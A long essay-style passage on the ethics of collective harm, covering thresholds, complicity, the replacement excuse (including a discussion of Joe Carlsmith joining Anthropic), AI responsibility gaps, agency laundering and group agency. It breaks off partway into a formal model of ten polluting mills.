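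In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that buffers give the buyer an excuse only if demand is predictable. Someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons should be quite unsure how many others are about to do the same, and so can't be confident that the threshold is far off.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, adds that buffers move the thresholds but don't remove them. To know that a purchase is safe, a buyer would need to know roughly where the thresholds now are and how many other people will buy. Budolfson stipulates both numbers in the T-shirt case, but Hedden doubts that even industry experts could work them out for chicken, especially over the long run, when this year's profits affect next year's investment. The expected effect need not be a whole bird either, since a hundredth of a bird is enough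 if a bird's suffering is a hundred times as important as the pleasure of the meal.

Hedden concedes that ignorance of the two numbers would not be enough if someone had arranged the supply chain to keep them apart, as Richard in effect has. He sees little reason to expect this among many independent farms. Both sides therefore accept that the answer depends on evidence about the particular process, and the evidence on meat is poor. According to *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. The lake is an easier case because it has no buffer, so a fish that nobody catches stays in the water.

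### Effects too small to feel

The expected-value answer also requires a threshold. Julia Nefsky doubts there always is one, and adapts another of Parfit's examples to show why. Ten thousand men lie in the desert, in pain from thirst. Ten thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart to be shared equally among the men. One more pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop. It is hard to believe that a single extra drop ever makes a man feel better, however many he has already had.

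Hedden uses the case of the torturers with a single victim to argue that at least one press must make the pain worse, even though the victim could not say which. Suppose that every press left the victim in exactly as much pain as before. If each person in a line is exactly as tall as the next, the first is exactly as tall as the last, and pain should work the same way. A thousand presses would then be exactly as painful as none, which is absurd.

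Nefsky replies that arguments of this kind resemble the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing enough grains plainly does. She argues that a paradox needs to be solved and can't serve as a proof against opponents. Hedden answers that "painful" is a vague word, like "heap", but how painful a state is comes in degrees. Chappell makes a similar point about fisheries in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021). It may be vague when a stock stops being healthy, and luck may affect when it fails, but some particular number of fish removed will still make the difference, even if we can't tell which number it is. The agony must come from some of the presses, which favours Hedden and Chappell, though their argument leaves open how much any one press adds.

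Nefsky raises another objection in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, which would hold even if every case had thresholds. It compares two imaginary drivers. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies off for weekends and takes her SUV along a scenic highway on Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and very occasionally drives an old car to the woods to hike. One of Green's trips could produce the same emissions as one of Lavish's and give as much pleasure. The economist and philosopher John Broome has put the expected harm of a drive in an SUV at about a dollar. On that estimate, if each trip is worth more than a dollar to the driver, neither woman does wrong, and if it is worth less, both do. Nefsky thinks that Lavish acts wrongly and Green does not, a conclusion that cannot be reached by weighing each trip separately. A defender of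 that method could answer that Green does a small wrong once in a while and Lavish does it several times a week. This explains why Lavish is worse, but it implies that Green's drive to the woods is also wrong.

### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring something about without making the difference to it. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she describes a supporter of Hillary Clinton who thinks of her vote as real progress towards a win, although she has no illusion that the election will turn on it. Nefsky thinks the voter is getting something right. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out what Nefsky's account requires. An act of a certain kind can help to bring about an outcome if, when the person acts:

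- the outcome might fail to happen, at least partly because too few people act in this way, and
- the outcome might happen, at least partly because enough people do.

Asker illustrates this with passengers who bail out a sinking ship with buckets. If the ship has infallible pumps that will start just in time, the bailing is superfluous, even if it is what keeps the ship afloat. Without the pumps, nobody knows whether the passengers will bail enough. Each bucketful can then help, although the ship's survival is unlikely to depend on any one of them.

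Nefsky's account gives the lake families a reason to keep their old nets while it is still uncertain how many others will. Once it is certain that thirty-nine families will go on using the new net, the fortieth can no longer help save the fishery and can at most delay its collapse. The account therefore gives a participant little reason to leave a process that will certainly reach the same result whoever leaves.

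Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, challenges Nefsky's account by replacing the other people in the desert with machinery. Suppose one machine will pour either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. Adding a pint by hand looks pointless, because the men will be fine without it in the first case and no better off with it in the second. Yet they might still suffer for lack of water, so Nefsky's conditions seem to hold. She could reply that a machine doesn't act, and that the conditions require a possible lack of *acts* of pouring. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines with a pint each, as likely to pour as the people were. It would be strange if a pint could help alongside people but not alongside machines that behave the same way.

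Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails the tests Nefsky sets for other accounts. One test is that the reason to act should be strong enough to outweigh a minor gain in pleasure or convenience. The two conditions establish only that the outcome is open, and it is hard to see how they could measure the strength of the reason they provide. Someone deciding whether to give up a pleasant Sunday drive also needs to know how strong that reason is.

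### Joining in

In his 2000 book on complicity, Christopher Kutz bases responsibility on what people intend when they act together. As Nefsky explains his view, a person takes part in a collective action by acting with a "participatory intention", which is an intention to do their part in a joint project. That person is a joint author of the result and can truthfully say "we did it", whatever difference their own contribution made. Likewise, a torturer who presses the button as his share of a joint torture is complicit in all of it, even if nobody could feel the shock he added.

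Nefsky objects that this can't explain why anyone should pour a pint into the cart. If the pint is useless, it is unclear why pouring it counts as doing one's part. If it counts because it expresses solidarity, then holding up a supportive banner would do just as well, and the donor could keep the water. These objections have less force against someone who has already joined in a harm, because the torturer can't plausibly claim that his contribution was too useless to count as torture.

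Kutz's account has a bigger limitation when applied to impersonal processes, because competitors usually have no joint project. On his account, the crew of one boat are complicit in what the crew does because they are fishing together. But the forty families are rivals, and none of them intends to do its part in emptying the lake. For scattered individuals like these, Kutz appeals to what their acts express.

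Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren drop the requirement of intention. They argue that people take part in a collective harm if they add to whatever quantity causes it, such as the tonnes of fish landed, and that this alone gives them a reason to stop. This view fits the lake well. Nefsky doubts that adding to a quantity matters in itself. If a vending machine sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change, adding a dollar to a ten-dollar note increases the money in the machine, but the hungry hikers still get two bars. She thinks the view is plausible only when we tacitly assume that the addition might do something.

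### Duties without blame

Iris Marion Young asked what participants should do next. Her social connection model began with activists' claim that people who buy clothes have some responsibility for the sweatshops that make them. This sounds odd if responsibility means what it usually means in court, where someone has to be at fault for a particular event. Young argued that the shoppers share a duty to change the process because they take part in it, as the neighbours, lenders and planners do in the case of Sandy.

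In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr (2020) divides the social connection model into two principles. The first assigns the duty to all and only those who participate in the unjust process. The second determines roughly what they should do, based on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act together. A shopper might press a local store to stock fairly made clothes, while a global brand can deal with the factory owners directly. The workers have the strongest interest in change and know most about the conditions. Nobody has to do everything at once. Gunnemyr compares the duty with a parent's duty to see that a child learns to swim, which leaves the parent considerable choice about how and when.

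Young's model makes the inefficacy problem less pressing, because a campaign can achieve what a single shopper can't. But the problem remains, because the success of a campaign with ten thousand members seldom depends on any one of them. Nefsky has made the same point about petitions and protests.

Gunnemyr argues that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a duty. People who campaign against fur or rhino horn generally don't buy either, and it would be strange to tell them it is none of their business. McKeown has suggested that everyone in the global economy is connected to every injustice within it. Gunnemyr replies by imagining a community of scientists who have lived off the grid for years and invent something that would greatly improve conditions in garment factories. If they could share it without much sacrifice, they surely should, even though they have never bought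 a shirt.

Some cases suggest that taking part in an unjust practice is not sufficient for a duty to reform it. Teenage girls held in debt bondage by brothel owners in Thailand are part of the trade, but nobody can expect them to reform it. A garment worker may be able to join a union but know that she could not feed her family if she did. Young answered that victims know most about the harm they suffer, and that her model opens people who do nothing to criticism but not to blame. Gunnemyr thinks that even constructive criticism is misplaced when the person criticized is locked up.

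Gunnemyr argues that the model is appealing because participants usually have some other feature that does ground a duty. They may help to cause the injustice, be to blame for it, benefit from it, be able to reduce it, or belong to a community with its victims. Other duties, such as the worker's duty to her children, can outweigh the ones that result. On the lake, an owner of several boats who also chairs the fishing association would then have much stronger duties than a deckhand, although both go out every morning. This seems right, and it also implies that a legislator who has never fished there may have a stronger duty than either.

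Kahn argues in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* that when no existing body can prevent a harm of this kind, individuals have duties to help create institutions that can prevent it reliably and fairly, together with duties of restraint. If the lake has no council, the families should try to set one up and limit their own part in the harm in the meantime.

### When someone else would do it anyway

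So far the participant's excuse has been that their contribution is too small. The replacement excuse, that someone else would do the same thing if the participant refused, can apply even to an act with enormous effects. Venkatesh takes an example from Bernard Williams (1973), in which a chemist called George is offered a job developing chemical weapons. George thinks nobody should develop them, but if he refuses, another scientist will take the job and do the same work.

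Expected value can't rescue the objection to taking the job, as Venkatesh points out. There is a threshold, because it matters a great deal whether anyone does the work, but someone is certain to cross it. The general sum is:

difference made = h − (q × h′)

Here h is the harm George would do in the job, h′ is the harm his replacement would do, and q is the chance that there is a replacement. If h and h′ are both 100 units and a replacement is certain, George adds no harm by accepting. If the chance of a replacement is only 90 per cent, he adds 10 units of expected harm. If the chance is still 90 per cent but the replacement would be a zealot who does 120 units of harm, George reduces the expected harm by 8 units by accepting.

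The excuse therefore defeats a claim about consequences only if a replacement is practically certain and would do at least as much harm, just as soon. Often the replacement is partial. Venkatesh mentions emissions under a cap-and-trade scheme, in which firms buy a limited number of permits to pollute. If a household uses less carbon, its suppliers need fewer permits, and other firms can buy the spare ones. But not all emissions need permits, so cutting a tonne probably still reduces the total, though by less than a tonne. On the lake, the family that keeps its old net leaves two tonnes of fish a year in the water, and the more of these its neighbours catch, the shorter the three months' delay becomes.

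Competition makes it more likely that others will replace a participant who refuses to take part. Venkatesh applies this point to Young's account of the clothing industry, where a manufacturer that treated its workers better would lose its orders to a harsher rival. The excuse that someone else would do the same thing is therefore strongest in processes that nobody can stop alone.

If a replacement is certain, George leaves nobody worse off by taking the job, but it does not follow that he may take it, because he may still wrong someone. Even Budolfson, who is very sceptical about the effects of a single purchase, accepts that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the victim would have suffered just as much without the extra attacker. Williams used George's case to argue that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, which a comparison of outcomes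 leaves out. Someone harmed by George's work could therefore still object that he did it to them, even if it would have happened anyway.

Anyone who makes the second complaint still has to show what was wrong with the act apart from its effects. This is easy for an assault and much harder for buying a T-shirt. Budolfson doubts that buyers can be complicit by supporting a seller if their purchase changes nothing, not even the seller's revenue.

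The excuse also fails for the participants as a group. Suppose that ten chemists are qualified for George's job and each would take it if the others refused. Each can truthfully say that refusing would change nothing, but only because of what the other nine would do. If they all refused, nobody would develop the weapons. They therefore have a reason to agree to refuse, and a chemist who has tried to arrange such an agreement and failed has a better excuse than one who never tried. Experiments are needed to show whether people behave worse when they know that someone else would replace them.

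### Working at an AI company

Companies that build advanced AI can also say that if they stopped, others would build it anyway. In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, to help design Claude's intended character and the document that describes it. His essay from that month, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, discusses whether to work for such a company. It considers the objection that Anthropic does more harm than good because it intensifies a race between companies, brings dangerous systems closer and may eventually deploy one that destroys humanity.

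Carlsmith tentatively thinks that Anthropic is good for the world on balance. It can do useful things that other companies are less likely to do, and he thinks these outweigh its "marginal role" in the race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He is less sure of this than he would like to be.

Carlsmith brings in the replacement excuse with the word "marginal", which means counting against Anthropic only the danger it adds to the race. For the balance to be positive, rivals must be able to replace much of the harm Anthropic does but little of the good. Both claims may be true, but each needs its own evidence. A rival might copy Anthropic's safety practices, which would make the good more replaceable, or speed up because of Anthropic's products, which would make the harm less replaceable.

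Carlsmith also says the company's overall effect is not decisive, provided his own work there does good. He knows people working on AI safety at institutions he thinks are more likely to be harmful, and believes they are right to be there. They resemble George when a zealot would otherwise take the job. But the good someone does in a job also depends on who would have taken it instead. If an equally able philosopher would have taken Carlsmith's post, he contributes only the difference between the two of them. He does argue that his background suits him especially well to the work, and admits he is unsure whether he could do more good elsewhere.

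Some of Carlsmith's critics replied on the forum LessWrong, under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. One asked why he was comfortable taking shares in the company, arguing that someone who evaluates Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune by finding that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for reasons such as security and family, and to reconsider later. An Anthropic employee wrote that the value of their own shares hardly affected their decisions, and another commenter answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

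This criticism damages the replacement excuse more than most arguments, because nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, or with a different philosopher in the post. Anyone estimating the difference has to rely on judgement, and Carlsmith is paid by the company whose effects are in question. This doesn't show that his estimate is wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to the judgement of people who have nothing to gain from the answer.

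Other readers challenged Carlsmith on his own beliefs. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. If that is a claim about what companies may do to people, then showing that working at one does more good than harm does not answer it, just as a person may not join an assault because their replacement would be worse. Carlsmith responds by supporting coordinated and enforceable limits on AI development. He rejects the argument that people who want such limits should always work outside the companies, because a company can share evidence of danger and support regulation.

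Kahn's duty to help build institutions would apply fairly strongly to Carlsmith. One commenter asked why he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. The ban would last until there was strong public support for superintelligence and scientific consensus that it was safe. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. Carlsmith replied that he was unsure what kind of public support should be required, and that he might still sign.

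The commenters also asked when Anthropic should drop out of the race. One quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who had moved to Anthropic and was giving his personal view. If a company had an AI capable of unlimited harm and saw concrete signs that it was trying to do harm, Karnofsky would say, "I don't want to be a part of this." He did not make this depend on what rivals would do. If the signs were unclear, he would mainly ask what a pause could accomplish. It might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh and carry on. The best evidence about which is more likely comes from cases where companies have actually paused.

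## Philosophical arguments on who answers when a machine makes the decision

A chemist who says that someone else would have taken the job still admits doing the work. People who build or use a learning machine may be able to deny even that. Suppose the lake families let software direct their boats, and it learns from each day's catch. One morning it sends a boat onto rocks where nobody told it to go, and two of the crew drown.

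### Machines whose makers cannot predict them

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

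Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they meet the control and knowledge conditions.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, in response to surroundings its maker has never seen.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can then predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for what it does in that case.

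One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns by trial and error to shorten waiting times. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the best possible average waiting time, but it cannot predict who will have to wait or when. The manufacturer also cannot remove the errors, because the lift needs them to learn. Matthias also thinks that society will not give up such machines and cannot have an expert supervise each one. For example, a program that looks for lung cancer is useful in remote clinics because they have no pathologist, so there is no expert to check its results.

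The third step is true of particular errors but not of kinds of error. The lift's manufacturer knows that somebody will be left waiting, just as a fisher knows that somebody will suffer if everyone buys the net. Matthias replies that we cannot tell from a statistic what will happen in a single case, and so cannot use it to settle who is responsible for that case. But he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without advertising its dangers. His cancer program is also deliberately designed to err towards false alarms, because missing a tumour is worse. Whoever chose that design foresaw that it would frighten healthy people. They may have had excellent reasons, but a patient wrongly told that she has cancer can still ask them to explain those reasons.

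In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. In his example, which *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* quotes, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Sparrow rules out the programmers, because they did not control what the system learned to decide, and the commander, because the orders did not determine the target. He rules out the machine because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Since he thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

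### Whether there is a gap and whether it matters

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that machsine decisions leave no gap in responsibility. John Danaher (2022) summarises the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace what the machine did to some human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not something we can blame, then it is a mistake to demand a responsible party, as it would be when lightning strikes a barn. The comparison is weak, though, because nobody builds lightning or makes money from it, and people who demand an explanation from a manufacturer are not obviously mistaken.

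Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that gaps may exist but thinks they are rarer than Matthias suggests. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without checking what could go wrong, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is plainly to blame for not taking care. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone took due care and nobody meant any harm. This also weakens the worry that gaps will make people careless, since careless people can still be blamed.

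In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Marc Champagne objects that a responsibility gap that is not a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had anticipated this objection. He writes that if the definition of a gap includes the claim that somebody *ought* to be responsible, then his view is that there are no gaps. The objection would therefore change only what his position is called.

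Champagne's other objection is more substantial. He argues that telling engineers to foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do is useless, because such a machine makes its own decisions. He compares it to a cartoon revolver loaded with little cowboys, who may fly off in any direction they like. This is a much stronger kind of autonomy than Matthias's lift has. But whoever sells such a machine knows that it will make its own decisions. Champagne accepts something close to this, since he wants companies to agree publicly, before they release a machine, to bear the consequences of whatever it does.

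Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in 2025 that these gaps are neither new nor avoidable, a question that formal theorems also address. Champagne quotes his comparison with a soldier who takes every reasonable precaution, shoots an arrow into a war zone and kills someone. If the soldier is not responsible, such gaps can arise without AI. Champagne answers that an arrow can only go astray, while an AI system can do something unexpected even when it is working as designed. But Matthias himself describes a gap that involves no machine learning. A technician steers a Mars vehicle by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. Learning machines may make such cases much more common, and a company that profits from these machines is in a different position from an unlucky technician.

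Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. For example, a doctor may have two patients, aged 80 and 50, and be able to save only one. Danaher thinks such choices can be tragic, meaning that whichever obligation the doctor fulfils, she fails to meet another and something morally bad remains. She can persuade herself that the choice was not tragic, make it and live with it, or hand it to someone else.Passing it to a colleague only moves the burden, while a machine might lighten it, but only if people do not then hold the doctor responsible for what the machine picks.

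Danaher claims only that handing a tragic choice to a machine is sometimes worthwhile, and he adds that designing the machine can also involve a tragic choice. If the machine favours the patient with more years left to live, whoever wrote that rule has in effect made the doctor's choice for every future pair of patients. The doctor may feel less troubled, but the family of the patient who dies can still ask why age counted.

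### Many hands before learning machines

Long before Matthias wrote, political theorists had trouble finding anyone to blame for decisions made by large organisations. Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. He proposed judging each official on their own contribution and excuses. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, or blaming everybody, because either would mean ignoring what each official did. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software, which teams often assemble from parts that other people wrote.

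In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) notes that many of the best-known cases are large disasters caused by humans, and cites one from the philosopher Philip Pettit. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and nearly two hundred people drowned. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to convict.

*Uncovering the gap* (Joan Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of dividing responsibility among many people or to a problem about groups. In a 2024 outline of the argument, Llorca Albareda considers three views of AI. If an AI system is not a moral agent, or is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, we still have to work out which of the many human contributors is responsible for what. If it can bear responsibility, we should think of it and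 the humans as a responsible collective.

This fits most real systems, which have large teams behind them, but not all cases. Königs stipulates that his engineer designs, programs and operates the vehicle alone, to keep the two problems separate. If she had been careful and the vehicle had injured someone anyway, perhaps nobody would be to blame, even though only one person was involved. Llorca Albareda grants that AI adds some new things to be responsible for, such as the databases and criteria that developers use in training, and that its effects are wider because it is used almost everywhere.

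### Too many people who must answer

Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the usual trouble with AI is the opposite of a gap, because too many people are responsible. By responsibility Kiener means answerability. An answerable person owes those affected an account of what they did and why they thought it justified. On his view, someone is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

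- they caused the harm or contributed to it, and
- they had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

He calls this *strict* answerability because it does not require any fault. His main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Like every driver, he had an obligation to guard against hitting people, and he did everything anyone could ask of him. Kiener thinks the parents are still entitled to an answer from him, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not prevent it. Most philosophers who write about answerability disagree. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that the driver is not answerable for the accident because it does not reflect any judgement of his.

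Kiener bases his argument on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after we fail to act on it. If I had reason to take my children to the beach today and did not, I now have reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver cannot give the parents their child back, but answering them is at least part of the next best thing. If he said that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would also be showing them contempt.

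Kiener offers this as the best explanation of how the driver ought to behave, not as a proof. A sceptic could say that the driver should talk to the parents out of ordinary decency, and that this does not make him responsible. Kiener can reply that decency would also lead a bystander to talk to them, but the parents have a right to demand it only from the driver. That seems correct, although the driver bears little responsibility if he can fulfil it in two sentences.

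Many more people are answerable for a crash when a machine is driving. Kiener imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Either different software or different tyres would have prevented the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for all of it. If someone dies, the death cannot be divided between them. A smaller contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer, but does not remove it. The testers, interface designers, safety consultants, regulators and executives also contributed, and all of them had some obligation to guard against crashes.

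Kiener does not hold people answerable for harm they would have caused but did not. Suppose Dan's settings make the car crash, but a fault in Carol's backup system would have made it crash anyway. Then Dan is answerable and Carol is not. This counts against the replacement excuse, because the chemist George would have to answer for the weapons he developed, however many other chemists were waiting for his job.

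Kiener admits that having too many answerable people is also a problem. Demanding an answer from everyone is impractical, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unfair. He suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer. If a carmaker announces that it will answer for every crash, others can hold it to that without treating it unfairly. The carmaker was already answerable, so the announcement does not create a responsibility from nothing. But the people with the most to answer for often have the least reason to volunteer, which weakens this solution.

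Strict answerability is harder to apply to markets, because everything then depends on the second condition, and we must first settle what participants owe each other. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI has an obligation to guard against its normal risks, which is plausible for a carmaker. It is less obvious that a family with a better net had an obligation to guard against the collapse of the fishery. If the families had that obligation, all forty are answerable, but if they did not, Kiener's condition gives us no reason to say that any of them is.

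### Answers, blame and repair

Kiener's scheme provides someone to give a public account of the harm a machine has done, but a victim may also want someone to blame and someone to pay. Danaher describes a 2020 European Commission report on self-driving cars that lists all three as things people may look for and not find after such harm.

Payment is the easiest to separate from blame. Matthias mentions that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and Königs also distinguishes the duty to compensate a victim from being to blame. A law can make a carmaker pay for every injury its cars cause, however careful it has been. Victims of AI could therefore have a right to compensation even if nobody is culpable, though many ethicists worry that they would not, according to *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*. Legislators may not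 pass such laws, however. Eva Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the European Union has revised its rules on product liability, but that a directive on liability for AI, proposed in 2022, was dropped in 2025.

Kiener doubts that people would still need blame if they had a fair and workable practice of answering to each other. He does not rule blame out, because the answers may reveal that somebody was at fault. This view seems right for the lorry driver, who does not deserve punishment even if the parents want it. It is less satisfying for a ferry company. Suppose fifty employees each explain, truthfully, that they followed the procedures and did their best. The families of the drowned then have fifty acceptable answers but still do not know why the company ran its ships that way. If they blame anyone, it may have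 to be the company itself.

### Hiding a responsibility that does exist

Some people could answer for a decision but use a machine to avoid doing so. Trystan Goetze points out on the Blog of the APA that when a financial adviser turns someone down, that person can ask for reasons and complain to a supervisor or regulator, but a computer responds only to the inputs it was designed to process.

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call one version of this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. Their first example has no computer in it. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so. To avoid the anger of those who teach it, she appoints a committee of people she knows will vote against it, and then says that the committee decided. In general, people launder their agency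 if:

1. they are morally responsible for some area of decisions,
2. they give another person, process or thing a part in causing what happens there,
3. they present it as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable,
4. this obscures how far they themselves caused the result, and
5. they therefore fail to give a proper account of it.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department had appointed the committee because she believed in democratic decisions, she would have to account only for appointing it, even if she could guess how it would vote.

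Rubel and colleagues apply the test to the ride-hailing company Uber. To keep drivers working, its app reminded them how close they were to their earnings target for the day. That may be manipulative, but Uber openly said what it was doing, so it was not laundering. The app also told drivers when to expect higher fares because of high demand, for example on New Year's Eve. If enough drivers turned up, supply caught up with demand and the higher fares disappeared. Travis Kalanick, then the head of Uber, said of such fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." This account leaves out that Uber designed the pricing system and sent the messages.

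In 2012 the school district of Houston, Texas, set out to dismiss its least effective teachers, and identified them with commercial software that estimated each teacher's effect on test scores. In the first three years it removed between 20 and 25 per cent of those with the lowest rating. Teachers could not check their scores, because the method was a trade secret. The district would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because that meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed everyone else's. A court agreed with the teachers that this violated their right to due process. The district told these teachers that they were ineffective, although the American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that such rankings are unstable.

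Courts can also prevent the laundering of responsibility. When a Wisconsin judge mentioned a commercial risk score in sentencing Eric Loomis, the state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it. It also barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. Rubel and colleagues see this as putting responsibility back on the judge, though they admit that the judge may have found his reasons after seeing the score.

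They leave open whether responsibility gaps exist, but observe that claiming one can be a form of laundering. If a toy robot knocks over a child, and the manufacturer says nobody could have predicted what the robot would learn, the claim draws attention away from the decision to sell a heavy, unpredictable toy without enough testing. In 2023 Matthias himself told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

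The writer Dan Davies uses a broader term, "accountability sink", in his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). For example, when an airline cancels a flight, the employee at the desk is following a policy they cannot change, and the passenger has no way to reach whoever wrote it. The organisation therefore does not learn from the complaint. A firm may adopt fixed rules because they are cheaper, then find that it gets fewer awkward questions. Competition could then spread accountability sinks among firms that never set out to hide anything. Other sinks work in reverse, with a supervisor taking the blame for a machine's error.

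### Whether the process itself could answer

If no individual can be held responsible, perhaps the company, the machine or the market can. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be responsible in its own right if it faces a choice in which it could do right or wrong, can understand and weigh the reasons on each side, and has enough control to choose between the options.

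A group that meets these conditions can reach conclusions that most of its members reject. Suppose the lake council has three members and will limit the catch if the stock is falling and a limit would help. Its members vote on each question separately:

| | Is the stock falling? | Would a limit help? | Favours a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
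| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the council follows its answers to the two questions, it imposes a limit that two of its three members oppose. The decision results from the council's procedure and the reasons it has accepted, so it makes sense to ask the council to defend it. A ferry company can likewise receive warnings, consider them and change its routines, so it is reasonable to blame the company even if no employee did anything very bad. Blaming the company doesn't have to excuse its directors.

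A market has no such procedure. It never considers options and chooses one. If shoppers learn that a firm mistreats its workers and buy elsewhere, the firm's sales fall, but only the shoppers have weighed the reason. Nobody can complain to the market and get a reply. Without a council, the forty families can't answer as a group either, though they could form one. Kalanick's remark therefore shifted responsibility from a company that could give reasons to a market, which can't.

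It is harder to say whether machines can be responsible. According to Danaher, List suggested in 2021 that we might treat some AI systems like group agents and give them a certain kind of moral and legal responsibility. Matthias's lift clearly fails the second condition, because it cannot understand why stranding somebody is bad. A chatbot that can discuss the reasons for and against an action comes closer to meeting it, but philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot understands those reasons. Buddeberg reports that most philosophers still deny that AI systems can be responsible. Even if an AI system could be, it would have no money to compensate anybody unless the law required someone to provide it.

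### Sharing responsibility for AI

Buddeberg thinks the debate focuses too much on who is liable for a particular accident, and draws on Iris Marion Young and the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel for a broader idea of responsibility. Apel held that before anyone has a specific duty, everyone who can take part in public discussion shares a responsibility to find problems, discuss them and make sure someone deals with them. For Buddeberg, this includes questioning the rules we use to judge AI, as well as checking whether companies follow them.

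Buddeberg's evidence that AI involves structural injustice comes mainly from *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant. It describes people in East Africa and South-East Asia who label data for AI companies on very short contracts, for long hours and at or below subsistence pay. She compares them with the garment workers in Young's essays, but argues that few users know the data workers exist and that it is much harder to avoid AI than to stop buying cheap clothes. She supports international trade unions, stricter regulation and higher taxes on AI companies. Like Young, she holds that the workers share the responsibility, so Gunnemyr's objection that some victims are in no position to act also applies to her.

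Buddeberg holds that the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success. That is easier to accept for a duty to keep talking about a problem than for one that a worker would lose her job by fulfilling. She also says that shared responsibility supplements individual responsibility and does not replace it. This distinction matters because a company could use the idea of shared responsibility to avoid its own, by calling for a debate across society about harms it could stop by itself. Buddeberg suspects something similar of the technology companies that ask governments to regulate AI, and thinks at least some of them care more about profit than morality.

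## Formal models of races nobody can stop and decisions nobody answers for

People who take part in a harm often say that nobody could have stopped it. They may mean that no single participant could have, or that no group of participants could have. A small model with invented numbers shows how much these two claims differ.

### Ten mills on a river

Ten mills draw water from one river and put their waste back into it. Filtering the waste costs a mill 3 a year. Each mill that dumps its waste unfiltered costs every mill 1, itself included, because they all have to clean the water they use. If D mills dump:

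a mill that dumps gets −D

a mill that filters gets −D − 3

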